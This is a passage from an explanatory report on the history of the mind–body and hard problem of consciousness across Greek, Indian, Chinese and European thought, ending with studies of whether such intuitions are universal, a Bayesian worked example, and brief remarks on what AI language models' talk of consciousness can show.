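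Aristotle answers briefly that smelling is perceiving, whereas the air merely becomes perceptible. As Caston admits, this more or less restates the difference Aristotle set out to explain.

Elsewhere, Aristotle holds that nobody can see something without being aware of seeing it. He uses this against earlier thinkers who believed the eye is made of fire. They had noticed that people see a flash when they rub their eyes in the dark. Aristotle replies that an eye made of fire would see itself all the time, and we would be aware of it.

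Aristotle then asks how we perceive that we see. Suppose that when I look at a blue sky, a second perception makes me aware of my seeing. I would then need a third perception to be aware of the second, and so on without end, unless one of these perceptions is also a perception of itself. Aristotle concludes that we may as well say this of the first. In Caston's reading, a single act of seeing is directed at the sky and also, "on the side", at itself.

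This leads Aristotle to a further puzzle. We see only what has colour, so if we perceive our own seeing, it would seem to need a colour too. He tentatively suggests that what sees is "in a way coloured". Caston takes him to mean that an experience of a blue sky has its own felt character, which is not the sky's colour and is more than the experience being about something blue. If Caston is right, Aristotle had at least the beginnings of a concept of phenomenal consciousness.

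Catherine Osborne reads the passage differently. She thinks Aristotle is asking how we can tell which sense we are using, for example that we are seeing rather than hearing. Even Caston says Aristotle's main concern isn't whether consciousness is irreducible. Aristotle wanted to know how awareness of seeing is built into seeing. Someone could answer that question completely and still wonder why seeing feels like anything.

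### Why isn't the mind–body problem ancient?

In a 1966 paper, the philosopher Wallace Matson argued that when Greek thinkers from Homer to Aristotle drew a line between mind and body, they put sense perception on the body's side. In his view, they could be puzzled about how a body reasons, but not especially about how it feels pain or sees colour. Plato's *Phaedo* fits this view fairly well.

In *Is an Aristotelian Philosophy of Mind Still Credible?* (1992), Myles Burnyeat argued that no modern philosopher could share Aristotle's idea of matter. He was arguing against the claim that Aristotle anticipated functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of. In *Hylomorphism and Functionalism* (1992), Cohen sets out Burnyeat's argument and replies to it.

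The dispute is about what Aristotle meant when he said that a sense organ receives the form of an object without its matter. Richard Sorabji reads this literally, as saying that the jelly in someone's eye turns red when they look at a tomato. On this reading, the reddening is a physical process, and one can ask how it relates to the experience of red. In *The Spirit and The Letter*, Caston traces the long controversy that followed to a single footnote.

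According to Burnyeat, Aristotle thought that seeing red is just the eye becoming aware of red, with no underlying physical process for the awareness to arise from. On this reading, Aristotle took animal flesh to be capable of awareness by nature, and saw no more need to explain this than a modern physicist sees to explain why matter exists. The mind–body problem we inherited from Descartes starts instead from matter that merely takes up space. Burnyeat concluded that we should "junk" Aristotle's philosophy of mind because nobody can believe in matter as Aristotle conceived it any more.

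Cohen objects that Burnyeat conflates two claims. The first, that receiving a form is an act of awareness, has some support in the texts. The second is that an animal could perceive with no physical change at all, and Burnyeat doesn't show that this follows from the first. Caston adds that Burnyeat later accepted that the sense organ undergoes the same sort of change as the air, though he did not think it an ordinary physical change.

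Aristotle saw no explanatory gap on either Burnyeat's or Caston's reading. If Burnyeat is right, Aristotle's idea of matter prevented the hard problem from arising. On Caston's reading, Aristotle noticed a question close to it, but nothing suggests that he thought it unanswerable.

Matson's critics point to earlier Greeks. An entry on panpsychism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quoted in the forum discussion *Why Did it Take So Long to Formulate the Mind-Body Problem?*, says that consciousness troubled philosophers 2,500 years ago in much the same form as it does today. But these thinkers were often trying to explain something other than consciousness. Diogenes of Apollonia, for instance, held that everything comes from air and that air is intelligent. He argued that without intelligence the world could not be so well ordered, with regular summers and winters. Like some modern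 panpsychists, he treated mind as basic to the world, but he did so to explain the world's order rather than because he found pain hard to explain.

### Can matter ferment into a mind?

Indian philosophers argued about materialism more directly. The Cārvākas, a materialist school, held that there are four elements (earth, water, fire and air) and that consciousness comes from their combination, just as ingredients that don't intoxicate on their own can do so when fermented together. Most of the school's writings are lost, and we know this argument mainly from opponents who quoted it. They report that Cārvāka commentators disagreed over whether the elements produce consciousness or only make it manifest.

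The comparison shows that a mixture can have powers its ingredients lack. It is less helpful for explaining experience, because "intoxicating" partly means that a drink makes people feel drunk, and a drink can do that only to someone who already has feelings.

The Nyāya school, known for its work on logic, gave several arguments that consciousness can't be a quality of the body. One is that a corpse keeps its colour and shape but not its consciousness. A materialist can answer that death changes the body so that it loses consciousness, just as wine loses its power to intoxicate when it turns to vinegar. Another is that qualities of the body are either perceptible through the outer senses, like colour, or not perceptible at all, like weight. Thoughts and pleasures fit neither group, because the person who has them perceives them inwardly.

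This second argument resembles Gottlieb and Lombrozo's finding that people are most doubtful that science can explain things an outsider could only guess at. It is a knowledge intuition, which Nyāya philosophers used to support a metaphysical conclusion. But they were mainly interested in the self, and argued that the same self must see a thing, touch it and later remember it. They believed the self is separate from the body but needs it to feel anything, so it has no experiences once it is finally free of the body.

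The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who probably lived in the sixth or seventh century CE, rejected both a lasting self and materialism. He opposed materialism in order to defend rebirth. The Buddha was supposed to have perfected his compassion over many lives, which would be impossible if each mind began and ended with a body. Dharmakīrti argued that a moment of consciousness must come from an earlier one, so the first moment in a newborn must come from a previous life. He held that the body can affect the mind but isn't its source.

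To support this, he argued that if one thing can change while another stays the same, the second is not the material from which the first arises. He thought mind and body were separate in this way, as are a cow and a gayal, a wild relative of the cow.

That test makes his case partly empirical. If every change in the mind goes with a change in the brain, as most neuroscientists now believe, the test does not show that the mind is separate. An explanatory gap would still remain. Dharmakīrti's principle that consciousness comes only from consciousness is closer to a modern intuition, but he used it to explain where a newborn's mind comes from.

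### Awareness and the things it reveals

The Advaita school of Hindu philosophy holds that awareness reveals itself. Advaitins compare it to a lamp, which lights up a pot in a dark room but can be seen without a second lamp. The Buddhist philosopher Dignāga defended a related view with a regress argument much like Aristotle's. He argued that if each cognition needed another to make us aware of it, the series would never end.

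Śaṅkara, the best-known Advaitin, replied in about the eighth century to the materialists, who argued that consciousness must belong to the body because it appears only where there is a living body. He answered that we also see things only where there is a lamp or some other light, yet seeing is not a property of the lamp. The body might likewise be something that awareness uses.

He also argued that awareness cannot be a property of the elements or of anything made from them. These are all objects of awareness, so if awareness were one of their properties, it would have to be its own object. He thought this was as impossible as fire burning itself or an acrobat climbing onto his own shoulders.

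This is the closest any of these traditions comes to the claim that a physical account would leave out experience. Advaitins also counted thoughts and emotions among the things that awareness reveals, so they distinguished awareness from thinking. But they did not find awareness hard to explain. They took it to be the only thing that is ultimately real, and found it harder to explain why awareness seems tied to many separate bodies.

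In a rare remark about people who weren't philosophers, Śaṅkara also wrote that the unlearned agree with the materialists that the self is just the conscious body. He thought it natural for people to confuse the self with the body, as when someone says "I am fat". He thus drew the opposite conclusion from everyday speech to Bloom, who took the phrase "my body" as a sign that people are natural dualists. Śaṅkara had a reason to associate materialism with ignorance, so his remark is weak evidence about what most people believed. But it does show that someone who defended a dualist-sounding view could think people had to learn it.

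### A knife and its sharpness

Buddhism made the question urgent in China. In the *Shenmie lun* ("Discussion on the destruction of the soul"), Fan Zhen (ca. 450–515) argued that the spirit (*shen*) ends when the body does. He complained that people gave nothing to poor friends but ruined themselves to support wealthy monks, who promised rewards after death.

Fan held that the spirit consists of the body and is what the body does. He compared the spirit to the sharpness of a knife. "Sharpness" and "knife" are different names, but no one has ever found sharpness outlasting the knife.

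Fan's treatise is a dialogue, and its unnamed questioner has a good reply. Wood has no *zhi*, which usually means knowledge. If a human body is stuff like wood and yet has *zhi*, then wood must have one component and a human being two. Fan also uses *zhi* for the hand's awareness of pain and itching, so the objection covers sensation as well as knowledge. The questioner is suggesting that ordinary stuff doesn't feel unless something is added to it.

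Fan says that a living human body, unlike wood, is the kind of stuff that has awareness. He says that a corpse is like wood and also lacks awareness. When the questioner objects that a corpse has the same bones as the living person, Fan replies that the bones have changed, as a green tree changes when it dries out.

This makes Fan's position surprisingly like that of Aristotle as Burnyeat reads him, because both put awareness into living matter from the start. But Fan's comparison with a blade calls for a fuller explanation. If you know how thin and hard a blade is, you can work out that it will cut. Fan doesn't say what you could know about a hand that would let you work out that it hurts.

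The questioner doesn't press this point, but asks whether a hand that feels pain can also tell right from wrong. Fan says it can't, because the heart does the judging. His evidence is that people with a diseased heart have disordered thoughts. He adds that if thought had no fixed place in the body, one man's feelings could lodge in another man's body. Fan still locates pain in the hands and feet, and neither speaker finds it mysterious there.

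Fan's Buddhist critics attacked his comparison of body and spirit to a knife and its sharpness. Xiao Chen argued that a knife and its sharpness can't be one thing, because heavy use can destroy the sharpness and leave the knife. Fan could have replied that a blunt knife has changed too. Xiao also cited Sun Bin, a general who planned his campaigns better than ever after his enemies had mutilated his legs. Another critic, Cao Siwen, argued that the spirit travels in dreams while the body lies still, so the two work together without being the same. These arguments are about thinking and the spirit's survival, and none of them depends on what it is like to dream or to be injured.

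### Counting hearts in early Chinese texts

Fan wrote after Buddhism had reached China, so his opponents' ideas were partly Indian. An independent case requires older texts. In *The Prevalence of Mind–Body Dualism in Early China* (2011), Edward Slingerland and Maciej Chudek examined writings from before 221 BCE. Many scholars have described early Chinese thought as holistic, with no real division between mind and body.

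Slingerland and Chudek tested whether early Chinese writers distinguished mind from body by studying the word *xin*, which means "heart" but is often translated as "heart-mind". They sampled passages from the surviving texts, and coders working independently recorded how each passage used the word. The *xin* was the only organ that writers regularly contrasted with the body. During the Warring States period, which ended in 221 BCE, writers came to associate it less with emotions and more with higher kinds of thinking. Slingerland and Chudek interpret this as a drift towards a way of thinking that people everywhere share.

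*Did the Chinese Have a Change of Heart?* (2012), a reply by Klein and Klein, objects that the dates of the texts are very controversial, that the coding may not measure dualism, and that much of the change over time comes from differences in genre. An invented example shows how genre could produce the result. Suppose that in every period *xin* concerns emotion in 80% of its uses in poetry and 20% of its uses in philosophical prose. If poetry supplies three-quarters of the early passages but only a tenth of the late ones, the emotional share falls from 65% to 26%.

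Slingerland and Chudek published a response, and Slingerland later used automated text analysis in work with other colleagues, which he describes in *Journal Articles & Book Chapters*. The choice of texts is still a problem. *Body and Mind in Early China and Greece*, by Lisa Raphals, discusses metaphors from technical traditions that Slingerland's survey of early Chinese metaphors doesn't cover, and specialists may well have talked about the body differently from philosophers.

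The objection about coding matters most for the hard problem. Fan also gave the heart a job that no other organ could do, yet he was as firm a physicalist as any ancient writer, so contrasting the heart with the hands does not prove dualism. Slingerland's *Mind and Body in Early China* (2018) claims only that a "weak" mind–body dualism is universal, meaning roughly that people see the two as different in kind. Even if he is right, an intuition that experience is special should have led early Chinese writers to use *xin* more for feeling and less for thinking, but they increasingly did the opposite.

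### Where did they put pain?

The main positions divide people up in different ways.

| | What is separate from the body | Where pain belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Plato's *Phaedo* | A soul that thinks | It comes through the body and distracts the soul |
| Aristotle | Nothing, except perhaps the intellect | To the living animal |
| Nyāya | A self | To the self, but only while it has a body |
| Advaita | Awareness | To the mind, which awareness reveals |
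| Fan Zhen | Nothing | To parts of the body, such as the hands |

Only Advaita separates awareness from both thinking and the body. This distinction counts against the view that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is purely an invention of modern Western philosophers, although Advaitins don't use their concept in quite the same way. It is still consistent with the training hypothesis, since the people who drew it had spent years studying texts and arguments.

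The traditions also had some contact with one another. Alexander's army reached India in Aristotle's lifetime, and Greek kings later ruled parts of the region. Buddhists brought Indian ideas to China, although according to *When Buddha Nature Was Not Buddha Nature* they were joining an existing Chinese debate about the spirit. Contact can't easily explain the similarity between Aristotle's regress argument and Dignāga's, because there is no sign that Dignāga knew Aristotle's work. Both probably noticed that we are usually aware of seeing when we see. That awareness may be a universal feature of human experience, but noticing it doesn't mean they found it hard to explain.

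Ideas about matter may explain some of the differences. Lucretius needed his nameless ingredient because he had already denied that atoms have any colour, taste or feeling. Fan and, if Burnyeat is right, Aristotle never thought of living matter as lacking feeling, and they saw no need to add it. Nyāya is an exception. Its philosophers thought the elements have colours, tastes and smells, but still argued that consciousness could not be another quality of this kind.

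## When did consciousness become a concept and a problem in Europe?

The word "consciousness" and the hard problem have separate histories. In the seventeenth century, European philosophers began using words like "consciousness" for awareness of one's own thoughts, but mostly to explain things such as what makes someone the same person over time. Some of them also noticed that they couldn't see how moving particles could produce a colour or a pain, but they seldom used the word "consciousness" to say so. By the nineteenth century, scientists were using the word to state the problem in nearly its modern form.

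### From shared knowledge to awareness of thoughts

The Latin *conscientia* originally meant knowledge that people share, as Hennig (2007) explains in *Cartesian Conscientia*. Someone who was *conscius* of a crime knew about it along with others, often from having taken part. Roman writers also described *conscientia* as a witness inside each person, which according to a proverb was worth a thousand other witnesses. Augustine later insisted that nobody can know whether another person's *conscientia* is pure, so by then the knowledge had become private, though it was still about right and wrong.

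In 1641 Descartes defined thought as everything in us of which we are immediately *conscius*. Scholars disagree about how new this was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Seventeenth-Century Theories of Consciousness* (2010) traces the modern, purely psychological concept to him. Hennig argues that Descartes hardly used the noun *conscientia* and never explained it. Since Descartes said that he gave words their traditional meaning unless he defined them, Hennig concludes that he used *conscientia* in its traditional sense, which no single modern word captures.

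Scholars also disagree about whether Descartes thought we are conscious of a thought by having a second thought about it. Udo Thiel's 2011 history *The Early Modern Subject* concludes that he did. Since Descartes held that we are conscious of all our thoughts, each second thought would then require a third, and so on, which is the regress Aristotle wanted to avoid. In a review of the same name, Rozemond objects that Thiel relies on another man's record of a conversation with Descartes. In that record, people reflect on their thoughts as often as they like, whereas Descartes's definition requires them to be conscious of every thought. She prefers the view that consciousness is built into each thought.

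On either reading, *conscientia* is a way of knowing one's own thoughts. Chalmers arrived at the hard problem by setting such abilities aside. In the Scientific American interview *David Chalmers Thinks the Hard Problem Is Really Hard*, he said that in the early 1990s he began to distinguish consciousness from functions like "self-monitoring", which he called the easy part.

### What philosophers used consciousness to explain

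The English philosopher Ralph Cudworth brought "consciousness" into philosophical English in 1678, partly to translate a Greek word in Plotinus that literally means "sensing with". He argued against Descartes that thinking can't be the essence of the soul, because the soul would then stop existing whenever someone slept without dreaming.

In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke defined consciousness as the perception of what passes in a person's own mind, and in the second edition he used it to explain personal identity. He imagined the soul of a prince entering a cobbler's body and bringing with it the consciousness of the prince's past. Locke thought the man with the cobbler's body would then be the same person as the prince, and answerable for the prince's actions. In his view, a person's identity extends as far back as their consciousness does, whether or not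 they keep the same body or soul.

Pierre Coste, who translated Locke into French in 1700, wrote *con-science* with a hyphen to distinguish consciousness from moral conscience. Hennig credits the philosopher Christian Wolff with the German term, *Bewusstsein*, which dates from the early eighteenth century.

*Consciousness in Early Modern Philosophy and Science* (Lähteenmäki, 2021) notes that philosophers of the period mostly used consciousness to explain other things and rarely thought that consciousness itself needed explaining. In 1728 Charles Mein anonymously published the first work devoted to the subject. He began by worrying that consciousness might be too obvious to need an explanation, or might be impossible to explain. Lähteenmäki also notes that the modern idea of consciousness as merely what experiences are like is almost absent from the period.

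This supports Machery's view that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is a recent product of philosophy. But historians who follow the word "consciousness" can miss discussions of experience that used other words. Locke, for example, wrote at length about colours and tastes, which he called "ideas".

### Where did colour and pain go?

A common explanation of the modern problem begins with physics. In *The Assayer* (1623), Galileo argued that matter has shape, size, position and motion, but that tastes, smells and colours exist only in the creature that perceives them. When a feather tickles someone, nobody supposes that the tickle is in the feather. Galileo thought that heat and colour, like the tickle, were in the perceiver. Physicists could then describe the world by its measurable properties, but this description left out colour and warmth, which had to be explained some other way.

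Descartes put sensations in the mind. He thought of matter as nothing but extension, or taking up space, and explained digestion and movement mechanically. According to Lähteenmäki, Descartes held that sensations belong to the body as movements in the nerves but count as thoughts as appearances. If Matson is right that earlier Greek thinkers assigned sense perception to the body, this was a major change. The felt pain of a toothache was now a kind of thought, like reasoning through a geometry proof, while the tooth was matter.

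### Can matter move, think or feel?

Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes in May 1643 to ask how the soul could move the body. One thing moves another by pushing it, she argued, and pushing requires contact and a surface. Descartes had said that the soul takes up no space, so it has no surface and can't touch anything. She later wrote that she would find it easier to believe that the soul was material than that an immaterial thing could move a body.

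In *The origins of qualia*, Crane (2000) divides the contemporary mind–body problem into the problem of mental causation, which Elisabeth raised, and the problem of consciousness. Elisabeth's question is a problem for dualists, and a physicalist can answer it by saying that the mind is part of the body. The hard problem, which is about consciousness, is mainly a problem for physicalists. *The Mind Body Problem* misses this difference when it calls the hard problem a "souped-up version" of the one Descartes and his critics raised in 1641.

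Cudworth came closer to the second. The English materialist Thomas Hobbes had written that colours and sounds are only a "seeming or fancy", and that in the body they are nothing but motion. Cudworth complained that materialists dismiss this seeming as unreal, when it is as real as any motion. Lähteenmäki thinks Cudworth was probably the first philosopher to object that materialism leaves out what thinking is like. But this depends on how we interpret one passage, and Cudworth doesn't say why materialists can't explain the seeming.

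Locke was more explicit. He said we can't conceive how any size, shape or motion of particles could produce the idea of a colour, taste or sound. He also imagined that a violet might look to one man as a marigold looks to another, and said that nobody can know the taste of a pineapple without trying one. So he had an explanatory intuition, the colour inversion case and something like the intuition about Mary, without the modern concept of phenomenal consciousness.

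Locke drew no dualist conclusion from them, since he held that, for all we know, God might have given some matter the power to think. He also did not regard sensation as uniquely mysterious. He thought nobody could explain how the parts of a solid body hold together, or how one body passes its motion to another.

In letters published in 1707 and 1708, Samuel Clarke and Anthony Collins debated whether matter can think. Clarke argued that a conscious being is a single thing, whereas matter always has parts, and that no arrangement of particles could form a single consciousness unless every particle were conscious. Collins replied that the particles of a rose together produce a scent that none of them could produce alone. His comparison has the same weakness as the Indian materialists' comparison with fermented drinks, because a rose smells sweet only to a creature that can already smell.

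### Leibniz's mill

In the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz asks us to imagine a machine that thinks, feels and perceives. If someone enlarged it until we could walk inside, as into a mill, we would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception. Philosophers often treat this as an early statement of the hard problem.

But Leibniz used "perception" for any state that represents many things at once, whether or not anyone is aware of it. He thought someone on a beach must perceive the sound of each wave, although they notice only the roar. His argument is therefore about how a machine with many parts could represent anything. Modern philosophers usually think representation is much easier to explain physically than experience is.

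Leibniz was more hopeful about explaining consciousness than his mill argument suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he may have been the first philosopher with a real theory of consciousness, and he wanted it to leave no unexplained gaps. On one reading, he thought perceptions become conscious when they stand out enough from the rest, as the sounds of many waves do when they combine. Other scholars think he held that a perception becomes conscious only when there is a second perception of it. Both readings have him explaining consciousness in terms of perceptions, which he had already said could not be explained mechanically.

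### From reason to sensation

Three nineteenth-century scientists stated the problem in terms a modern reader would recognise. In an 1866 physiology textbook, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley wrote that consciousness arising from irritated nerves is as hard to explain as the genie appearing when Aladdin rubs his lamp, or as any other ultimate fact of nature.

The physicist John Tyndall gave a more careful argument in an 1868 address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He imagined discovering that the brain's molecules spiral to the right when someone feels love and to the left when they feel hate. We could tell from the molecules what the person felt, he argued, but we still wouldn't know why that motion goes with that feeling. Tyndall nevertheless expected science to find such correlations for every thought and feeling.

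In 1872 the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond told a meeting of scientists in Leipzig that we would never understand why the movements of atoms in the brain go with feeling pain, tasting something sweet or seeing red. He said this would hold even if we knew the position and motion of every atom, as astronomers know those of the planets.

In a later lecture, he listed seven riddles about the world. He thought the origin of simple sensation could never be explained, but that reasoning and language probably could be if sensation was taken for granted. Descartes, by contrast, had argued in 1637 that no machine could use language or reason as flexibly as a person, though he gave a mechanical account of much of what happens when an animal perceives. The main difficulty had moved from reason to sensation, where Chalmers also puts it.

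None of the three was a professional philosopher, which counts against the idea that only philosophical training produces the intuition. But they all knew a good deal of philosophy, and Huxley later wrote a book on Hume. Huxley and du Bois-Reymond also thought consciousness was one of several things science couldn't ultimately explain. Du Bois-Reymond's list included the nature of matter and force. Consciousness may seem more exceptional today partly because scientists have solved some of the other problems, such as the origin of purposeful design in living things, or have stopped worrying about them.

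### Qualia and the 1990s

In 1929, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis used the term "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, which du Bois-Reymond had thought nobody could explain. *A Short History of Philosophical Theories of Consciousness in The 20th Century* suggests that Lewis's work began to separate consciousness from intentionality, the property of being about something. Earlier in the century, G. E. Moore and Edmund Husserl had treated the two as intertwined. Later philosophers thought of consciousness as something indefinable that is added to beliefs and judgments and could be missing without affecting them.

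Thinking of consciousness as qualia alone makes zombies easier to imagine, because one can remove the qualia and suppose that the rest of the mind still works. Descartes's concept of thought covered willing, doubting and sensing, so a creature with no conscious thoughts would have no mind at all. *Experience and Structure* argues that Chalmers and others inherited their ideas of the elements of experience and of scientific explanation from Lewis and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. If science explains only structure, and qualia are whatever structure leaves out, then a gap follows from how philosophers have defined qualia and scientific explanation.

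Still, a definition alone did not make Chalmers's problem famous. He says he had no idea that the phrase "hard problem" would catch on as it did after his 1994 talk. Hakwan Lau and Matthias Michel offer an explanation in *A socio-historical take on the meta-problem of consciousness* (2019). For most of the twentieth century, they say, psychologists avoided consciousness because working on it could end a career. The scientists who took it up were often famous enough not to worry, including the Nobel Prize winners John Eccles and Francis Crick. Such scientists tend to try to solve the whole problem at once instead of answering smaller questions, such as why people don't report seeing an image when another quickly follows it.

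Lau and Michel argue that this starts a vicious circle. Few people can check such ambitious theories, so admirers accept them because of the theorists' reputations, and gain status by doing so. Peer review suffers, the field looks unserious, and funders stay away. Careful researchers then avoid the subject, which leaves it to other famous scientists with grand theories. Since the field has produced few good explanations, people conclude that consciousness is especially hard to explain. They call this "a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy", and contrast it with biology, where life stopped seeming inexplicable as researchers solved smaller problems such as heredity.

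Lau and Michel's account plausibly explains why the hard problem became so prominent, but it doesn't explain well why anyone has the intuition. Locke, Tyndall and du Bois-Reymond had it long before the taboo that they say starts the circle. Tyndall and du Bois-Reymond were also puzzled even when they imagined that science had found every correlation between brain and feeling, so their puzzlement didn't depend on the science being bad. Lau and Michel could answer that imagining a finished science is different from having one, and that people once found it just as hard to imagine a physical explanation of life. They accept that whether their account is sufficient is an empirical question.

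### Did the new physics create the intuition?

The case that physics was the cause is stronger, because the dates fit and the reasoning is easy to follow. If scientists describe matter without mentioning colour or feeling, nobody will find either in the description. Lucretius provides some independent support, since he had a similar view of matter and the same trouble explaining sensation.

But many people accept this view of matter without seeing a problem. Hobbes was content to say that sensations are motions. Most participants in Díaz's first survey agreed that brain activity fully explains pain, although they had grown up in a society that teaches children about atoms. Conversely, the Nyāya philosophers rejected materialism without holding this view of matter.

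The new physics therefore probably sharpened an older puzzle rather than creating it. Before Galileo, someone who wondered how flesh feels pain could be satisfied with the answer that living flesh is the kind of thing that feels. Afterwards, that answer no longer seemed to explain anything, because flesh was thought to consist of particles that differ from those of a stone only in shape, size and motion.

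It is less clear how many people ever felt the older puzzlement. Even Descartes, the philosopher people most often blame for dualism, told Elisabeth in June 1643 that people who never philosophise have no doubt that the soul moves the body and the body affects the soul, because they think of the two as a single thing. He had reason to say so, since he was trying to persuade her that everyday life teaches us about the union of mind and body better than philosophy does.

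## What do the findings imply about the mind, and about what to expect from AI systems?

Even if nearly everyone had hard-problem intuitions, they might not come from the way human minds are built, because universal traits aren't always innate. The intuitions could also be innate without showing up in what everyone says. AI systems could in principle help to show where the intuitions come from, because they have neither human brains nor human childhoods. But today's language models learn from text written by people, some of whom find consciousness puzzling, so a model's remarks about consciousness are weak evidence about the source of the puzzlement.

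### Does universal mean innate?

Hard-problem intuitions could be universal without being innate. People everywhere believe that fire burns because every society has fire and anyone who gets too close learns that it does. Similarly, everyone feels pain and nobody feels neurons firing, so anyone who thinks about both may find it hard to connect them.

An innate trait can also fail to appear. Berent and Sansiveri (2024), in *Davinci the Dualist*, give the example of birdsong, which depends on both innate constraints and the right experience. Learning can also hide an innate tendency. They suggest that people taught in science lessons that thinking happens in the brain may still be dualists at heart.

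People could therefore all report an intuition in a survey because they had all learned it, while an intuition that only half of them reported could still come from an innate tendency that schooling had suppressed in the rest. Universality is the strongest evidence of innateness when the intuition is odd, because it is harder to see how everyone could have learned it.

### How alike are people's philosophical intuitions?

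In 2019 Joshua Knobe argued that philosophical intuitions vary surprisingly little between cultures, or between adults and children. One of his best examples is an odd intuition about side effects. Adults are more inclined to say that someone caused a side effect intentionally if it was harmful than if it was helpful, even when the person didn't care about it either way. In one study, children aged three to five heard about Andy, who brings home a frog. In one version he knows it will upset his friend Janine, and in the other he knows it will make her happy, but in both he doesn't care. Most three-year-olds couldn't understand that he didn't care, but four-year-olds could, and they already judged the case as adults do.

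Parents are unlikely to teach their children this. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe says the obvious explanation for such patterns is that they have an innate basis, though he accepts that there may be other explanations.

In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2021), Stich and Machery accused Knobe of cherry-picking. His 2019 paper cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants, while Stich and Machery listed 100 studies that had found differences associated with culture, age, gender, personality and other characteristics. Even without the three largest, these studies had over 93,000 participants. They also warned that it is risky to draw conclusions about innate features of the mind from Western students, who are often unusual.

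Knobe replied that a study can find a difference between groups and still show that they are strikingly similar. In one comparison, people in some societies, unlike most people, were more likely to call a helpful side effect intentional than a harmful one. In their version of the story, a High Chief caused the side effect. When a follow-up study in Samoa and Vanuatu made him a commoner, participants were much less inclined to say that he had helped intentionally. The original difference seems to have come from how people view chiefs rather than how they understand intentions. A survey about pain could mislead in the same way if people in one country trusted neuroscientists more than people in another did.

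The number of studies on Stich and Machery's list can't settle this dispute, because a large survey can detect a difference too small to matter, and many of the listed studies are about moral dilemmas, which people discuss openly. Knobe suggests that culture may influence intuitions more on topics that adults discuss with children, such as morality and religion, than on topics that hardly anyone mentions. Beliefs about what the dead can do vary a lot from country to country, which fits his suggestion. Few parents tell their children whether neurons could explain a toothache, so if Knobe is right, intuitions about that should vary less. Nobody has yet compared societies on this question.

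Knobe concedes one of Stich and Machery's points, that philosophers are often the exception. For example, many philosophers think that whether a person knows something depends partly on how much is at stake, but a study of 3,530 people in 19 countries found almost no sign of this intuition. Stich and Machery list other cases in which most people seem to disagree with philosophers, including the robot that sees red and a comparison of how Americans and South Koreans think about pain. If agreement between cultures is evidence that an intuition is innate, the innate view of pain may be the ordinary one, that an ankle pain is in the ankle, rather than the one that gives philosophers a hard problem.

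### What does variation rule out?

Irvine argues that any explanation of why people have hard-problem intuitions must also allow for people who lack them, and that this is especially awkward for realists, who think phenomenal consciousness exists and is roughly as special as it seems. Illusionists think it is an illusion produced by how the mind represents itself.

Illusionists can account for variation in hard-problem intuitions more easily than realists can, because they don't need a close link between consciousness and the intuition. A realist would like to say that people find consciousness puzzling because they have noticed that it really is. But presumably almost everyone is conscious, so if consciousness itself produces the intuition, it is hard to see why so many of Díaz's participants didn't report it. The realist can reply that thinking style or education determines who has the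 intuition, but then consciousness is a smaller part of the explanation.

Realists can reasonably answer that consciousness could explain what people notice, while attention or teaching explains who notices it. Similarly, everyone with normal eyes has a blind spot in each eye, but few people notice until someone shows them how to find it. Irvine allows for a middle position of this kind and says that her argument is far from decisive. The blind-spot comparison has a weakness, though, because almost anyone who tries the test finds the spot, whereas some philosophers study the arguments about consciousness for decades and still see no hard problem.

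Irvine also points out that people may differ in how seriously they take an intuition. Two people might both feel that pain can't just be neurons firing. One might dismiss the feeling, as we dismiss the impression that the sun moves round the earth, while the other might build a theory on it.

Finding out exactly where the intuitions come from might not show who is right about consciousness. According to White, in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, dualists, physicalists and people who deny that consciousness exists can all explain why people say there is a hard problem. He thinks they could also all explain why a future AI system said so.

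### Four possible sources

The innate hypothesis could mean that the intuitions come from features found only in humans and creatures very like them, or that any system that represents its own states in a certain way would have the intuitions. Together with culture and philosophical training, this gives four possible sources.

The first is self-modelling. Chalmers suggests thinking about how to build a robot that perceives the world and talks about it. The robot would need some record of its own states, such as seeing something red. A useful record could leave out how the camera and circuits produced that state. If asked how it knew that a box was red, the robot could then say only that it saw red. It might go on to judge that seeing red has a simple quality that appears nowhere in its circuit diagram.

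Chalmers doesn't think a self-model is enough by itself to produce hard-problem intuitions. People also represent their own beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, but they rarely find these as mysterious as colours or pains. Anyone who traces the intuitions to a self-model therefore has to explain what is special about the way a system represents its perceptions and sensations.

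The second source is the pair of systems Bloom and Berent describe, one for understanding objects and one for understanding minds. An AI system could represent its own states without having either system. The third source is language and culture, and the fourth is philosophical training.

Hard-problem intuitions may have more than one source. Self-modelling could give people a faint sense that something is missing from physical explanations, and their religion or a philosophy course could then turn that sense into a definite opinion.

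### How much can one survey tell us?

Bayes's rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. For each hypothesis, you multiply how likely it seemed beforehand by how likely it made the evidence. You then divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose someone thinks each of the four sources is equally likely to be the main one, then reads about Díaz's last survey, in which 41% of participants leaned towards a problem intuition about pain. The second column of numbers shows, for each source, how likely they think a result of roughly this size would be if that source were the main one. All the numbers except the 41% are invented.

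| Main source | Probability before | Chance of such a result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modelling | 25% | 20% | 0.0500 | 25% |
| Human pair of systems | 25% | 20% | 0.0500 | 25% |
| Language and culture | 25% | 25% | 0.0625 | 31% |
| Philosophical training | 25% | 15% | 0.0375 | 19% |

The survey barely changes this person's mind, because each hypothesis can explain the result fairly well. If the intuition is innate, some participants may have lost it when they learned about the brain. If it comes from philosophical training, the wording of the questions may have suggested it to participants. Someone who started out 70% confident in the human pair of systems, and divided the rest equally, would still be 70% confident.

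Other people might choose different numbers, but very unequal ones would be hard to justify when a single paragraph changed so many of Díaz's participants' answers. More surveys of the same kind would help less than we might hope, because they could all be wrong for the same reason if they used the same wording and recruited people from the same website.

A more unusual finding could change this person's mind much more. Suppose researchers found a community where nobody had studied philosophy or neuroscience, but almost everyone wondered how a body could feel pain at all. The person might give this finding a 60% chance if the source is either self-modelling or the human pair of systems, 10% if it is culture and 2% if it is training. The probabilities in the last column of the table would then become about 45%, 45%, 9% and 1%.

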